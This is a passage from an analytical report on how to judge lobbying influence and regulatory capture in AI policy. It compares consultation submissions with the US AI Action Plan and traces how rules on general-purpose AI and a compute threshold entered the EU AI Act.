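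Changes in vocabulary can still be worth following up. Vasilescu (2018) describes research showing that the wording of EU tobacco legislation moved away from the language of public-health submissions and towards the industry's. For a handful of AI clauses, a person can read the submissions alongside the drafts. An unusual phrase that appears first in a group's submission and then in the law is better evidence of influence than a shared opinion, although both texts may draw on a third document.

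### Reconstructing the decision

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step to find out what caused it. A researcher collects drafts, letters, press reports and interviews, then checks whether each step led to the next. According to Dür, researchers have used this method more than any other to study interest groups in the EU. His main example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the Single European Act of the 1980s and the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies. Cowles based her case on the group's access to senior decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign, which coincided with the revival of European integration.

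Done well, process tracing lets a researcher test rival explanations, which a score cannot do. Its main weakness is that lobbying often leaves no documents. A researcher who finds no link between a group and a clause may conclude that there was none, even if the group lobbied by phone. Dür therefore expects process tracing to understate influence. This could easily happen with the AI Act, which was settled in closed talks.

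Researchers who find the documents may still disagree about what counts as influence. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that prevented an EU compensation fund for oil spills and pushed decisions to the international level, as it had wanted. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Many disputes over AI rules also concern technical questions, such as how much computing power brings a model under a law, and the answer can decide which companies the law covers.

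### Asking the people involved

Researchers can also ask insiders who they think influenced the rules. Political scientists call this attributed influence. The answers are relatively easy to collect, and insiders may know about conversations that nobody wrote down.

They also have reasons to mislead. A lobby group may exaggerate its influence to please its members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise. People also tend to exaggerate their opponents' power. Dür reports that nonprofits and business lobbyists working on EU trade policy each complained about the other's influence. Outside experts are less partisan, but they may repeat a group's reputation or generalise from one famous case. In AI policy, if a safety nonprofit claims to have written a clause and an opponent says that "doomers" wrote it, their agreement is weak evidence, because both sides benefit from making the nonprofit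 look powerful.

Because these methods err in different ways, Dür recommends combining them. One established combination uses a group's view of its own influence, other participants' views of it, and the researcher's reconstruction of events. He admits there is no agreed way to resolve conflicting results.

### When influence amounts to capture

An accusation of regulatory capture requires more evidence than a claim of influence does. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that a regulated industry's benefit from a rule is "deeply insufficient" to establish capture. The industry might benefit by coincidence, because officials made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter from the same book, adds that officials may have been representing an interest they were right to consider.

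Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest. The accuser must also show that the special interest deliberately pushed for the change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss think observers see capture far too often. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. The letter contains only Olney's prediction, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

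Dickinson (2026) similarly argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies are likely to shape the AI rules meant to constrain them, because they are organised and the public is not. That is a good reason to look closely at a frontier model law, but it cannot show that a company captured any particular one. The same standard applies to complaints about safety nonprofits, since Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can in principle capture a rule too. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, from weak capture, where the rule is worse than it should be but better than nothing. Proof of capture is therefore not always a reason to repeal a law.

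Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply this thinking to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts and asked which channels of influence mattered most in US AI policy. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer debate towards some problems or solutions, for example by warning that regulation would lose a race with China | 15 |
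| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials privately, at panels and at dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund university labs or supply computing power, which affects what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts, such as what is in their training data, or publicise only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to engineers and well-known chief executives | 7 |
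| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although this is the usual meaning of "capture" in public arguments about AI. The numbers show what experts considered important, so they have the weaknesses of any survey of insiders, and they are nearly three years old. Wei and colleagues asked only about industry, but nonprofits can use several of the same channels, including funding researchers and suggesting which risks deserve attention.

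A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news articles from around large global AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies use a tactic widely, but researchers need evidence from the drafts and the people who wrote them to determine whether it changed a particular clause.

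### Four questions for each case

1. **Was the request on record before the text changed?** A dated submission, register entry or leaked letter can establish this. Public comments to US agencies, such as those Tran and colleagues collected, also carry dates. A press release issued after the vote does not help. Private documents are especially valuable because, as Wei and colleagues note, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

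2. **Did the text move towards the request?** The answer has to name the baseline. A group that helped to put a duty into the first draft may spend the next two years losing parts of it, and both facts belong in the account.

3. **Who else wanted the same?** If large companies, rights groups and several governments all asked for a clause, one nonprofit's support for it explains little. A request that only one group made is easier to trace. The position of the decision-makers themselves matters here too, because they may have needed no persuading.

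4. **Is there evidence of what moved the decision-maker?** The best evidence is a record from the time, such as an email from a drafter asking for wording, or an official's note explaining a change. Later testimony is more useful when it comes from someone who gains nothing by giving the group credit. Without any such evidence, the most that anyone can say is that the group got what it wanted.

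## What consultation submissions show

When a government asks for written comments on an AI policy, companies and nonprofits put their requests in writing, usually with a date. Their submissions are therefore good evidence of what they wanted before the text changed, but weaker evidence of influence, because officials can read a submission closely and still ignore it.

### The EU's 2020 consultation

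Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission published a white paper and invited comments from 20 February to 14 June 2020. It received 1,216. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) leaves out 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, companies and business associations sent 201, NGOs 109 and academic institutions 85. Trade unions, public authorities and others sent the rest.

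The Commission's questionnaire asked respondents to rate six worries about AI, such as breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Respondents also rated six possible legal requirements on the same scale: good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged the ratings in each set and used a regression to estimate the typical score for each type of organisation.

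| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for compulsory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than NGOs and wanted laxer rules, but the two groups differed on rules by only about half a point, and the typical business still rated compulsory requirements as more than "important". Technology companies wanted rules roughly as strict as other businesses did. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

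Respondents agreed partly because of the questions they were asked, since few organisations will tell the Commission that human oversight is unimportant. The disagreements appeared in the free-text answers, where respondents could discuss who would check compliance and who would pay when something went wrong. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European arm warned that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, opposed self-regulation and wanted a trusted outsider to assess compliance.

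The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover five of the six requirements. Measured by preference attainment, nearly every respondent succeeded, but this is poor evidence that any of them persuaded the Commission, which had already suggested those requirements in the white paper.

The study can't separate safety nonprofits from other NGOs either, because its NGO category includes consumer organisations and groups working on every other kind of cause. None of the six worries was specifically about mass deaths or loss of human control. When the consultation closed, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, hardly anyone was asking for rules on general-purpose models.

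### The sources that American commenters cite

Tran and colleagues compared how much evidence commenters gave US agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests, then dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of which came from individuals. After they also removed mass-campaign letters and unreadable files, 2,664 comments remained. An AI model extracted the citations, and in tests it found between 81% and 90% of those that human readers had marked.

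Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a civil society comment of the same length cited about nine, or 2.32 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.95). Compared with businesses, universities cited 2.40 times as many sources, trade associations 1.67 times as many and individuals 0.62 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to their associations.

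These numbers weaken but don't rule out one version of the capture argument, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. A developer can describe its own test results without citing a source, and it may be the only organisation that has those results. Citations may also be less independent than they look, because some are to the commenter's own work. 38 organisations, 13 of them from civil society, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

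Because the civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of options presented to officials. That seems generous, since a group can cite court rulings, journal articles and government reports that all support the same conclusion, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. They also sorted organisations by federal industry codes, which do not separate safety nonprofits from rights groups. The figure of 2.32 therefore describes civil society as a whole and could be quite wrong for the Center for AI Safety.

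Nor could the researchers test whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the 40 proposals and requests never led to a regulation.

### Whether comments change rules

Studies of US rules on other subjects do measure outcomes. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence was greater when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

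The detail in companies' comments may be part of the reason. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that regulated firms filed the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. If AI rules follow the same pattern, a company's specific objection to one paragraph may count for more than a nonprofit's longer list of sources.

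In *Hearing, not heeding*, Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, tracking changes to the binding provisions separately from changes to the preamble, where the agency explains itself. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies were especially likely to cite comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them. Love argues that agencies want a record that will stand up in court, because judges can strike down a rule if the agency failed to consider serious objections. A group cited in a final rule can therefore say that officials dealt with its comment, but the citation alone doesn't show that they took its advice.

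Love's result is compatible with the Yackees', because agencies may reject most of what they cite and still accept more from business than from anyone else. Stuart Shapiro, in the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically major rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. This difference probably favours companies in AI rulemaking, since a company can gain a lot from a narrower definition, while a safety nonprofit often asks for a new duty.

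All of these studies cover formal rulemaking, where researchers can compare a draft with the final rule. Many AI consultations in the US are only requests for information, so they have no draft, and the agency can publish whatever it likes afterwards.

### What governments did with comments on AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three AI consultations. Australia asked for views on responsible AI in 2023 and received 510 submissions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked in early 2024 about models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and received 326. Colombia received 73 on its plan for adopting AI.

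Colombia's ministry left its comment form open for just over a week and published the final plan six days after closing it. The ministry said the comments had improved the plan, but its structure and content were unchanged from the draft. The NTIA acknowledged seeking comments but did not show how they affected its report. Australia did the most, with an interim response that linked public concerns to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. It also responded to named submissions, including one from the US software company Salesforce. Aaronson and Moreno still rated none of the three governments as responsive.

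That rating relies on governments explaining their decisions, so it can miss influence that nobody wrote down. Many of the anonymous commenters in the US strongly favoured open models, and the NTIA's report of July 2024 advised against restricting them for the time being. The advice matched these commenters' views, but it is unknown whether their comments influenced it.

A government may also have good reasons not to say whose advice it took. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The group explained how it had revised the draft, but it summarised the feedback without attributing it to anyone, because it had promised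 respondents privacy on its feedback form. Outsiders can see what changed by comparing the two versions, but they can connect a change with a respondent only if that respondent published its submission.

The consultation on Britain's AI white paper closed in June 2023. In its response of February 2024, the government reported 409 written replies from companies, trade bodies, regulators, academics, civil society groups and members of the public. The response summarises the replies question by question and rarely links a position to a named organisation, so it is a poor source for what safety nonprofits asked for.

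Ministers kept the white paper's five principles and its decision not to legislate straight away. They added £10 million to help regulators build expertise and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. The most important change was that the government now accepted that developers of highly capable general-purpose models would probably need binding duties in time. Safety nonprofits could count that as progress, but the government's own work on frontier models explains the change at least as well as the consultation does. Between the white paper and the response, ministers had set up a taskforce on frontier AI, hosted the Bletchley summit and founded an AI Safety Institute.

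### The US AI Action Plan, request by request

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April. The plan came out four months after the comment deadline, so anyone can compare it with what the submissions requested.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used an AI model to sort the rest. They counted 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as vague or off-topic. The civil society category is broad. It includes private individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo, and the researchers manually added a nonprofit made up of technology companies.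 The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) is similarly hard to classify, because the Forum is a nonprofit that works on the most serious risks from AI, but its supporters are the companies building the models.

The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, OpenAI and Anthropic are four respondents worth comparing. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) first proposes a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control, then compulsory off-switches and government visibility into superintelligent systems. It also proposes stronger antitrust enforcement, a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion, and export controls on advanced models.

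The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* presents its proposals as ways to "protect U.S. leadership and global stability". The White House already shared these general aims before it received any submissions, so they cannot be traced to one. The comparison below therefore uses only specific requests.

OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of regulations" and asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. It also wanted to keep the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, to build up its own capacity to test powerful models, and to tighten export controls on computing hardware and on some model weights.

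The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes the plan's goals as nonbinding, so a request from a consultation submission that appears in the plan had not yet become a rule.

| Request | Who asked, among the four | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on systems that could escape control | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
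| Compulsory off-switches | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
| Ban on superhuman persuasion | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
| Stronger antitrust enforcement | Future of Life Institute | Absent; the plan orders a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI |
| AI free of ideological agendas | Future of Life Institute | Present, for models the government buys |
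| Protection of critical infrastructure | Future of Life Institute | Present, including a centre for sharing threat information |
| Government insight into the most powerful models | Future of Life Institute and Anthropic | Partly present, as testing in partnership with companies |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Anthropic | Present, mainly as stricter enforcement |
| Export controls on models | Future of Life Institute and Anthropic | Absent; the plan encourages open-weight models |
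| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI | Partly present, as possible limits on funding for states with burdensome rules |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Absent |

None of the Future of Life Institute's most distinctive requests were adopted. There are other plausible explanations for the requests that were. Trump's order of January 2025 had already called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so the institute was repeating the president's own position on this point. This is sensible lobbying, since organisations often include welcome proposals to get a hearing for unwelcome ones. Simply counting the adopted requests would therefore overstate the institute's influence.

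The infrastructure clause more closely matches a submission from True Ventures, a venture capital firm, which had asked for an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center". The plan sets up a body with exactly that name. Even this is weak evidence of influence, because American industries have run information sharing and analysis centres since the late 1990s, and an official could easily have added "AI" to the name without reading the firm's letter.

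Testing is the clearest example of something both sides requested. The institute wanted the government to understand the most advanced systems, and Anthropic wanted national security agencies and the Commerce Department to evaluate them. Anthropic went further than its industry usually does, writing that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems". The plan tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models together with their developers, but it does not require developers to take part. Both filers got the activity they wanted, and the clause cannot be explained by either submission alone.

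Industry was divided on other clauses. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, and IBM warned against heavy regulation of open models, while Anthropic wanted some weights restricted. The plan sided with Meta and IBM. Google, Meta and several venture capital firms joined OpenAI in seeking preemption of state AI laws, but only Congress can pass a general law overriding the states, and the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. The plan's funding clause was a weaker substitute that the administration could order by itself. Hundreds of the comments in the Harvard study condemned AI as theft of creative work, but the plan included no copyright clause for either creators or OpenAI.

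Nonprofits on both sides of the argument over catastrophic risk complained about industry's role in the process. In an April talk, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, accused companies including Anthropic and Microsoft of exaggerating the China threat and undermining state laws (Brakel (2025), in *The White House AI Action Plan*). A day before the White House released its AI Action Plan, 95 groups, including unions, parents' groups and privacy advocates, signed a resolution against industry-driven AI policy. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth" (Fortune, 2025).

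The plan partly matches Kak's prediction. Large companies had asked for faster data centre permits, support for open models and pressure on state rules, and the plan included all three. But before the consultation opened, Trump's January order had already announced the aim of removing barriers to American AI. The administration may therefore have favoured these measures anyway, which could also explain the Future of Life Institute's success. The plan does not attribute any of its recommendations to a commenter. Meetings between companies and White House officials may have mattered more than the submissions, but the submissions cannot show whether they did.

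The plan also directs money to research that safety nonprofits had reason to like, on control, robustness and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this clause as the heart of the plan, but warned that the limits on state funding could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. The praise came after publication. Crediting any group with the clause would require finding a request for it dated before 23 July, and then ruling out the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as its source. DARPA had funded work on explaining AI systems since the 2010s, and the plan puts it in charge of the new programme.

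## How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no clause on general-purpose AI. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A language model can do both and has no single intended purpose, so its developer had almost no duties. The Mozilla Foundation, in *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, called this "a major loophole". The final Act places duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful models.

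### The first drafts

The Future of Life Institute published its first comments, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, on 4 August 2021. Its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* listed the main requests, including assessing all the risks of an AI system instead of classifying it by a single use. This idea leads naturally to rules for general-purpose AI.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, wrote the first draft article on general-purpose AI. Under this draft, the Act would apply to a general-purpose system only if its developer gave it a purpose that the Act covered, or if someone built it into a covered system. The article therefore mostly kept developers of general-purpose AI outside the Act. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis in Chinese at Peking University, compares this article with the later drafts.

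By May 2022 the Future of Life Institute had drafted replacement articles for the Act, which it published in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Under the draft, developers of general-purpose AI would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and pass an outside assessment before selling them. The institute's main arguments concerned biased outputs, extremist content and the costs to small companies, and it did not mention extinction.

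The same paper is good evidence that the institute was not alone. The institute took its argument about small companies from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that customers would have to make someone else's model comply with the law, and that this might be impossible. The institute also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the Parliament, had already suggested a version of its plan to cover such systems by default. Several governments had commented on Slovenia's article, and France, which was next to take the chair, was considering moving it.

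Later that month Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the institute's Risto Uuk argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that leaving these systems out endangered fundamental rights and safety. In October ten civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, used a letter published by the institute to ask for duties on developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

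In June 2022 the French draft would have made developers of general-purpose AI meet some of the high-risk requirements before selling it, unless their instructions ruled out every high-risk use. Companies were already objecting, and Google vice-president Marian Croak had publicly criticised the idea in April. At a meeting with the Commission in June, Google accepted duties to document its systems and inform its customers, but opposed putting the main burden on developers. The US government sent objections in October. In November, 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech government, which by then held the Council presidency, to delete the separate chapter on general-purpose AI.

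The Council's text of 25 November 2022 kept the chapter on general-purpose AI but left the requirements to a later Commission act, about 18 months after the law took effect. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's summary, presents this Czech version as stricter than the earlier ones, because general-purpose AI could in principle face all the high-risk duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* presents the delay as what companies had lobbied for. Both descriptions fit, since the Council widened the duties in principle but postponed them.

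In the same month Politico reported that the Future of Life Institute had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. The institute had only three people working on this in Brussels, according to a summary of the article by news.am. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, called them pragmatic and said "they raise a lot of good points". He did not work for the institute or share all its worries, which gives his opinion some weight, but he did not say that the institute had changed a clause. The companies had lost the argument over whether general-purpose AI belonged in the Act at all, but the Council had given them a delay on the duties themselves.

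In Politico's other example, the law came closer to what the institute requested. The 2021 proposal banned manipulative AI only if it used "subliminal" methods, and the institute wanted a wider ban. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, was pushing for one by late 2022. The final Act also bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm.

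### ChatGPT and the Parliament's text

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the date on the Council's text. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Three Council presidencies had already drafted rules on general-purpose AI by then, so ChatGPT's launch cannot be the reason the Act covers it. The launch is a more plausible reason for the Parliament's stricter approach in 2023.

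By March 2023 Tudorache and his co-leader, Brando Benifei, wanted to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would include many activities that were "not risky at all". In April the AI Now Institute and its allies argued in a brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), that the Act must cover general-purpose AI. The brief's leaders included Timnit Gebru, who in 2026 dismissed the companies' calls for a pause. It had 57 further signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. The AI Now Institute wanted the Act to cover more than chatbots, impose duties at the development stage, and prevent developers from escaping those duties with a standard legal disclaimer. These researchers were concerned about harms that had already occurred, but their demand was much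 the same as the Future of Life Institute's.

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It used the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford had coined for models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers of these models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, control the quality of their data and write detailed documentation. If their models generated text or images, they would also have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. The Parliament dropped the exception for developers who ruled out high-risk uses and did not exempt open-source models.

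Researchers disagree about whether companies' lobbying of the Parliament succeeded. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, argues that it did, because the Parliament gave up the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Wang argues that the Parliament resisted the lobbying, because its text was stricter than the Council's. They are using different baselines. The Parliament's text was better for companies than the March proposal, but much worse for them than the Council's text of December 2022.

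### The meetings of 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted policymakers' meetings on AI. Senior Commission officials reported 97 in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten of these meetings. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. That was about two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, while civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%.

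Meetings in the Parliament peaked at 67 in March, when members were discussing the high-risk proposal. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

For the Parliament, the researchers used data gathered on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a site that collects parliamentary records, so the figures omit the last eleven weeks of the year. They counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or the field for related files mentioned AI in any language. They then looked up each lobbyist and classified them as academia, civil society, industry, a public body or a trade association, leaving the category blank if they found nothing. This method includes AI meetings unrelated to general-purpose models and misses any meeting that a member labelled "digital policy". The researchers did not explain how they coded the Commission's meetings.

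The categories also hide relevant differences, since "civil society" combines safety nonprofits with rights groups and "industry" combines Google with small firms that wanted Google to carry the burden. Wang cites the Parliament's total as 287, apparently by mistake.

The count has no figures for the Council, where national governments did most of the softening. Members of the Parliament held 225 of the 277 meetings before the June vote, while they were writing the strictest version of the clauses. The count is therefore good evidence of unequal access but poor evidence of what access achieved. It comes from campaigners against corporate lobbying, whose article ends by comparing large technology companies to tobacco companies. This is a reason to question their conclusions more than their numbers, because anyone can check the Parliament's data.

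Some evidence about lobbying of the Council comes from documents that the Swedish government released under freedom-of-information rules. Google and Microsoft had each sent several position papers to national governments. Meta had sent a 134-page table that copied the format of the negotiators' own working document, with columns for the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Where the negotiators would write the agreed text, Meta put "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of articles. An official could have pasted these suggestions into a draft. Few nonprofits had the resources to do the same. The table also makes it easy to check which changes Meta asked for but didn't get.

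### Drawing the line between models

The three institutions began negotiating on 14 June 2023. In July the Future of Life Institute asked for compulsory outside assessment of all general-purpose AI, an independent EU office to oversee it, and an end to the Council's exception for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. It also wanted developers to run "know-your-customer" checks to find out who was building on their models and for what. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opposed treating foundation models separately from other general-purpose AI, because developers might then avoid the stricter category by blocking European firms from building on their systems.

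The Future Society asked for the reverse, although the Future of Life Institute was helping to fund it. Its paper *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, proposed three levels of duties, with the strictest for about ten developers of cutting-edge models. It suggested using training compute to identify these models until better measures existed. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

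| Date | Who | How to pick out the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | European Parliament | A new AI Office would issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", with no extra duties attached |
| 27 September 2023 | The Future Society | Training compute, as a stand-in for how general a model's abilities are |
| October 2023 | Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risk | 10^24 FLOP at first |
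| 13 October 2023 | Microsoft | A compute threshold for "advanced" models |
| October 2023 | Google | Performance tests instead of compute |
| 20 November 2023 | European Commission | 10^26 FLOP |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | 10^25 FLOP |

Supporters favoured a compute threshold partly because developers know in advance how much compute they will use, as it is one of their main costs. Models trained with more compute also tend to perform better. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper* from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, estimated that seven existing models exceeded 10^24 FLOP. He admitted that the measure had faults, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute, and a narrow system for drug discovery can be dangerous with little compute.

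Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) put more weight on these faults. Google argued that two models can use the same compute while only one of them goes through careful safety testing, and that small models could perform surprisingly well. It preferred to test what models do, as crash tests do for cars, but admitted that no established tests existed. It therefore wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, which would have left no firm rule until someone wrote them. The wider complaint, that the Act should regulate uses and not models, isn't only an industry view. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an academic article, calls the general-purpose category inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

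Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that Microsoft had inside information. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments a paper that fitted the plan for a special category of "very capable" models, four days before the press reported that plan. Microsoft may well have had a tip, but a small one would have been enough. The Future Society had already published a similar plan, and the Spanish government had consulted all the national delegations between 4 and 12 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that Google wanted negotiators to reject the category for the most advanced models. In its October paper, however, Google rejects a different category, for "general purpose systems at scale", and says that any extra category should depend on performance.

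### The push from Paris, Berlin and Rome

After the negotiating session on 24 October, agreement on different levels of duties looked likely. France, Germany and Italy then refused to accept binding rules for foundation models, and by 10 November the talks had deadlocked, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). On 19 November Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They also suggested "model cards", short documents in which a developer describes its own model.

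The French start-up Mistral, founded that spring, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha opposed strict rules for foundation models. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, had supported tighter AI rules as France's digital minister before he campaigned against them. Aleph Alpha met members of the German government 12 times between June and November, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August.

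Wang examined why these two young companies apparently succeeded where Google and Microsoft had struggled. He divided the negotiations into three periods, compared the drafts at the end of each and tested three explanations: the start-ups had exclusive access to their governments, made different arguments or seemed more believable. He accepted the first. He rejected the second because both groups of companies warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. He partly accepted the third, arguing that ministers trusted the start-ups more because they represented Europe's hopes of competing with America than because of their technical knowledge.

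The timing fits, and the French and German ministers did repeat the start-ups' arguments. However, Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments and infers that they lacked the start-ups' access, but the Swedish documents show that Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying governments too. France and Germany also had their own reasons to want a European rival to OpenAI, so ministers may have needed little persuading.

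Calling this a victory for Europe's smaller firms is also misleading. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, a reply to the three governments, points out that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 enterprises, did not want the burden to fall on firms that build on other companies' models. The institute also argued that nobody could enforce a voluntary code, and noted that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation.

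On 20 November the Commission tried to restart the talks with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It may have taken the figure from President Biden's executive order, which had used it three weeks earlier. A week later the negotiators were still stuck, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They reached a deal on 9 December, with the threshold at 10^25. Wang describes the threshold as operations "per second", but it measures the total operations used in training. He says only GPT-4 exceeded the final threshold at the time.

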